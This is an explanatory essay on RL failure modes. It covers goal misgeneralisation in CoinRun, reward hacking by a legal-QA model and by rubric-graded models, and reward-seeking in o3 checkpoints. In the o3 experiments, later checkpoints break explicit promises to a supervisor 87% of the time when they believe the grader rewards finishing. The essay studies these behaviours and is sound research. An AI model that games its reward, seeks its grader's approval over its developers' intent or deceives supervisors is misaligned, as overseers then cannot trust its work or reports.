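The best-known example of a shift error with a correct reward comes from CoinRun, a video game with computer-generated levels. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents that started at the left of each level and earned 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in test levels, the agents still avoided obstacles and enemies on their way to the right-hand end but generally ignored the coin.

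This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in a new environment but pursues a goal other than the one it was rewarded for. Langosco and colleagues took the term from Shah and colleagues (2022), partly to avoid confusion with a wrongly specified reward. In CoinRun the reward was specified correctly, since the designers wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded it for doing so.

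New inputs can also make an agent incompetent, so that it dies or gets stuck. To distinguish this from pursuing the wrong goal, Langosco and colleagues calculated the probability that an agent's path through a small grid came from heading for some square rather than from following a fixed rule with no goal. The probability was above 99.9% when the path led to where the goal used to be, and about 7% when the agent got stuck after starting from a new place. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

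An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes. In a later test, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 levels of *CoinRun* and tested it on 50,000 others with randomly placed coins. The agent got the coin in 59.1% of them, while a simple script that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.5%. Armstrong and colleagues think the agent did slightly better because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. They also saw it jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it.

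When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, goal misgeneralisation became much rarer, and it became rarer still as they raised the share. Yet at 2%, an agent that only moves right would miss only about 0.9% of the available reward, assuming it gets a randomly placed coin about 55% of the time, as in Armstrong and colleagues' test.

The kind of variety in training mattered more than the amount. The original training levels already differed in layout and difficulty, but none of those differences separated the coin from the right-hand end. Langosco and colleagues found a more persistent version of the problem in a maze game, where an agent trained with cheese always in the upper right corner learned to go to that corner. When the researchers let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner, agents kept relying on location until the region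 was quite large, even though this now reduced their reward.

Langosco and colleagues also point out a difference between goal misgeneralisation and a wrong reward, which is simple to check by applying the training reward to the policy's behaviour on the new inputs. An agent that runs past the coin scores badly on the training reward, whereas a policy that exploits a flawed reward scores well on it and badly on the true objective.

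### Did training select the wrong goal?

One could reply that goal misgeneralisation is over-optimisation, because training selected "move right", which is a proxy for "get the coin". Langosco and colleagues also call the learned goal a proxy. They expect agents to learn goals that are simpler than the intended one or that give more frequent feedback.

Another of their games fits this description well. The agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless.

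But the reply uses "proxy" for a goal that the agent learned, not for a measure that developers optimise. The CoinRun developers optimised the number of coins collected, and the agent's score was an accurate count of the coins it got on the training levels. Selection error requires a score that is too high, so it can't explain this failure. "Move right" and "get the coin" earned the same reward in training, so selection by reward could not favour either, and the agent probably learned whichever was easier.

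Stopping training earlier can help against over-optimisation, but it helps against goal misgeneralisation only if the agent pursued the coin at some earlier stage. The CoinRun experiment doesn't show whether it did, because it varied the training levels but not the length of training. Its result when the coin was placed randomly in 2% of levels suggests that once the training data distinguish the two goals, optimising for the correct reward leads the agent to pursue the coin.

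A more technical version of the reply is that the policy might have been exploiting errors in the agents' critic, a learned scorer that predicts future reward and guides the policy's training. In CoinRun, the critic did give much higher values to positions near the end of a level, and the presence of a coin made no significant difference.

Langosco and colleagues tested whether the policy was following the critic by making the end wall passable. The critic gave its highest value to the position just before the wall, so an agent pursuing that value should have stopped there or come back. Instead, the agent ran through the wall in all 114 trials. Exploiting the critic's errors therefore can't fully explain what the policy learned.

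Armstrong and colleagues' attempted fix also suggests that the agent lacked information. Their algorithm, ACE, collected unlabelled images from 50 of the new levels and produced two rewards that fitted the training data, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person then picked the correct reward, and after further training on it, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of the new levels. This evidence is weakened by the agent's extra practice in the new kind of level and by the fact that the researchers were testing their company's own proprietary algorithm.

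Some would still object that the developers' specification was incomplete, because training didn't cover what the agent should do if the coin moved. In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. When later given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time. The training reward was correct for every maze the agent had seen, but it didn't establish whether colour or shape mattered. A "right reward" here means only one that was right on the training inputs.

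### Wrong reward, familiar inputs

*Better Call Reward* reports an experiment with a wrong reward and no external shift. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on yes-or-no legal questions. They rewarded it for citations, legal jargon and word count, regardless of whether the answer was correct. The test questions came from the same 16 tasks as the training questions. During training, this proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero.

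The flat curve hides a collapse in accuracy. The true reward was 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 if the model gave no answer in the required form. These are the results for 320 test questions, with the last two rows calculated from the published figures:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answered in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct | 50.0% | 7.2% |
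| Wrong | 40.0% | 3.8% |
| Average true reward | 0.10 | 0.03 |

Before training, the model guessed at roughly chance level, so its right and wrong answers almost cancelled out. After training it rarely answered, which also gave an average near zero. If each unanswered question had counted as wrong, the average would have fallen from 0 to −0.86. Training can therefore do serious harm while the true reward stays flat, depending on how researchers score a missing answer.

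Judging from the training logs, the length limit may have caused this. The model had to put its answer on the last line, but the software cut off every response at 256 tokens. The reward kept rising with length up to about 308 words, which is more than fits in 256 tokens. Responses averaged 250 tokens over the second half of training, so many were probably cut off before the answer line. The model may also have learned to avoid giving a definite answer. Testing it with a higher length limit would distinguish these explanations, but the flawed reward would be responsible in either case.

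Accuracy fell early in training. On a smaller set of 84 test questions, it dropped from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45, out of 476 steps, while the proxy rose from −0.35 to −0.09. Unlike most gold-reward curves, this one shows no initial improvement in the true objective.

Like Karwowski and colleagues' proxies, this reward used no preference data, so gaps in such data can't explain the failure. The formula rewarded longer responses by design. The researchers also devised a separate warning score that measured how lawyerly a response looked. It rose from 0.84 to 0.98 and became useless as a warning, because it depended mostly on length and so shared the proxy's main flaw.

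These results come from one training run with one set of reward weights. The researchers didn't test the model on other kinds of legal task, so the study can't show whether the wrong reward would have done more harm on new inputs than on familiar ones.

### Wrong reward, new inputs

*Rubric Dropout* tests models on new inputs. The researchers trained Qwen3 models on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o mini grading each answer against a written list of criteria. Every 20 steps, they tested the models on outside benchmarks, where both GPT-4o mini and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the answers. The stronger model's grades served as the gold score. Late in training, the gold score fell much more steeply in science than in medicine. By step 600, the largest model's gold score in science was about 22 points below its peak.

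Finding the cause of this decline requires gold scores on familiar questions at the same checkpoints. If those scores fell just as far, the flawed reward alone could explain the decline. If they held steady, training would have made the policy worse specifically on new inputs. But for the training questions, the paper reports only GPT-4o mini's grades. These averaged 98% in medicine and 95% in science late in training, and we can learn little from them about the real quality of the answers.

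The paper's appendix provides a partial substitute. The science training set came from the same source as the science benchmark, so 335 of the benchmark's 703 questions had also appeared in training. The main results use only the other 368, but the researchers also graded the full set during training and report the same trends, slightly weaker. If the gold score had fallen only on new questions, including the familiar ones would have roughly halved the decline. The slight weakening suggests that answers to familiar questions also got worse, and that unfamiliarity was not the main cause of the decline.

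This inference is tentative because the paper gives no figures for the full set. The familiar questions also had different grading criteria from those used in training, so they were only partly familiar.

The remedy that the researchers tested gives further evidence about the cause, because it changes the reward and leaves the test inputs alone. At each training step, they left out a random share of the criteria. A shortcut that satisfies one generic criterion, such as "well-organized", then earns points only some of the time. The table shows the results for the largest model when they left out about half the criteria:

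| Subject | Training | Peak gold score | Average gold score, steps 400–600 | Average training reward, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | All criteria | 31.2% | 28.2% | 98.0% |
| Medicine | Half left out | 31.5% | 30.1% | 97.6% |
| Science | All criteria | 67.5% | 50.4% | 94.8% |
| Science | Half left out | 69.8% | 57.4% | 95.7% |

Leaving out criteria raised the late gold score in science by 7 points and barely changed the reward on training questions. The two smaller models also did better in science with this method. Exploiting a fixed reward therefore seems to have caused part of the decline on new inputs. But most of the decline remained, as the largest model still lost 16.4 points from its peak in science, compared with 21.5 when it trained on all the criteria.

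The answers also suggest exploitation. Late in training, the model trained on all criteria wrote mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the length limit. As in the legal study, it had learned a general way of writing that earned reward whatever the question. The size of the effect is uncertain, because nearly every result comes from a single run and the stronger judge may have become less reliable as the answers grew stranger.

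### Varying optimisation and inputs separately

A more direct approach is to change the strength of optimisation while keeping the inputs fixed, then change the inputs while keeping the optimisation fixed. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, proposes a protocol for this. It divides inputs into easy ones and a small share of hard ones, on which human feedback is biased. Researchers fit a proxy to the feedback and let a policy choose between two actions. The policy picks the first action with probability

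1 / (1 + e^−(λ × s)),

where s is how strongly the proxy prefers that action, and λ is the strength of optimisation. At λ = 0 the policy chooses at random. When λ is large, it almost always follows the proxy.

Gaikwad's first diagnostic raises λ and compares the proxy value with the true value on the same mix of inputs. The second increases the share of hard inputs and repeats the measurement. If h is the share of hard inputs, the true value of a fixed policy is

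(1 − h) × (average value on easy inputs) + h × (average value on hard inputs).

An invented example shows why both diagnostics are necessary:

| Optimisation | Value on easy inputs | Value on hard inputs | Average with 5% hard inputs | Average with 50% hard inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Strong | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.87 | 0.55 |

Stronger optimisation looks like a clear improvement when 5% of inputs are hard, but it does harm when 50% are. A researcher who tested only one of these mixes would see only one of these effects. In this example, training harder makes the policy more vulnerable to the shift, which is the interaction that the two-by-two design is meant to detect.

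The protocol is only a proposal, and the paper has placeholders instead of graphs. It would also need changes before anyone ran it. Feedback on the easy inputs is random, so a proxy fitted to it would learn nothing useful about them. The hard inputs already occur in training, so raising their share exposes the policy to more cases in which the feedback was biased but doesn't make the inputs unfamiliar. Testing for unfamiliarity would require a third group of inputs, absent from training, on which the feedback would have been accurate.

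### Do later checkpoints side with the grader?

A policy may also learn to do whatever it believes its grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards the right behaviour, such a policy acts just like one that does what its developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this tendency reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They looked for it in checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from one reinforcement-learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

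Their method changes what a model believes about its grader. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other set, the preferences are the other way round. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often it broke the promise, in about 300 trials per condition:

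| Checkpoint | Grader believed to reward finishing | Grader believed to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's behaviour depended much more on its beliefs about the grader than the early checkpoint's did. When the late checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it broke fewer promises than the early one, so it wasn't simply more dishonest.

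Højmark and colleagues used invented documents because a model might recognise a preference stated in a prompt as a test. But fine-tuning on the documents also lowered the rate of broken promises in both copies of the early checkpoint, perhaps because documents about honesty made honesty more prominent. The difference in rate between two copies is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

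A later checkpoint might also just be better at absorbing documents. To check this, the researchers used coding-style preferences, such as single or double quotation marks, and varied which parties held them in the documents. When the grader's preference conflicted with that of users or developers, the shift towards the grader's preference generally grew over the training run. When the conflict was between other parties, the shift stayed flat or changed comparatively little. These results are averages over 14 coding evaluations, and the trend was stronger in some than in others. Even so, a general improvement in absorbing documents is an unlikely explanation.

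This study comes closest of those here to showing that more training causes worse failures on new inputs. The researchers compared checkpoints from the same run, and the failure appears when the model's beliefs about the grader conflict with what its developers want. The comparison can't show whether flaws in the training reward were necessary for this failure. The model could have learned to seek reward under a perfectly accurate grader, as happened with goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun, or by exploiting a grader's mistakes.

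A second experiment shows that a wrong reward can make a policy more sensitive to its grader in situations outside its training. Højmark and colleagues compared gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, with a version trained to cheat on tests for reward. On average, the original model shifted 33 percentage points towards the grader's preference, while the version trained to cheat shifted 86. Finding out whether the o3 run had the same effect would require a parallel run with a more accurate grader.

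### Why training might spread the trait

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make some traits more common during reinforcement learning. The aim is to identify which pressures spread misaligned traits, so that developers can remove those pressures instead of training against each trait.

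The covariance identity for scoring errors also applies to traits if one replaces the error with a variable that is 1 when an output has the trait and 0 when it doesn't. The trait then spreads exactly when training favours, on balance, the outputs that have it, so any such account has to explain why training favours those outputs. A trait can spread without increasing reward itself if it tends to accompany something that does, so an increase in reward-seeking doesn't prove that reward-seeking caused the higher rewards.

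Reward-seeking may have an advantage over narrower habits because it can work in any environment with a grader. *Physics of RL* hypothesises that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In its toy mathematical model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the training is diverse enough.

A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that a trick works in only one environment, where it is initially 10,000 times as common as reward-seeking, and that each training step in which a strategy earns reward makes it 10% more common relative to strategies that earned none. If developers spend all 200 steps in that environment, both strategies gain equally and the trick keeps its lead. If they split the steps evenly between two environments, the trick gains for only 100 steps while reward-seeking gains for all 200, just enough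 to overtake the trick. With four environments, reward-seeking ends up about 160 times as common as the trick.

In CoinRun, more varied training reduced the failure because moving the coin lowered the reward of an agent that only ran to the right. But a policy that correctly predicts what its grader will reward loses nothing when developers add another task with another grader, so Højmark and colleagues expect that widening the range of training tasks may not remove reward-seeking.
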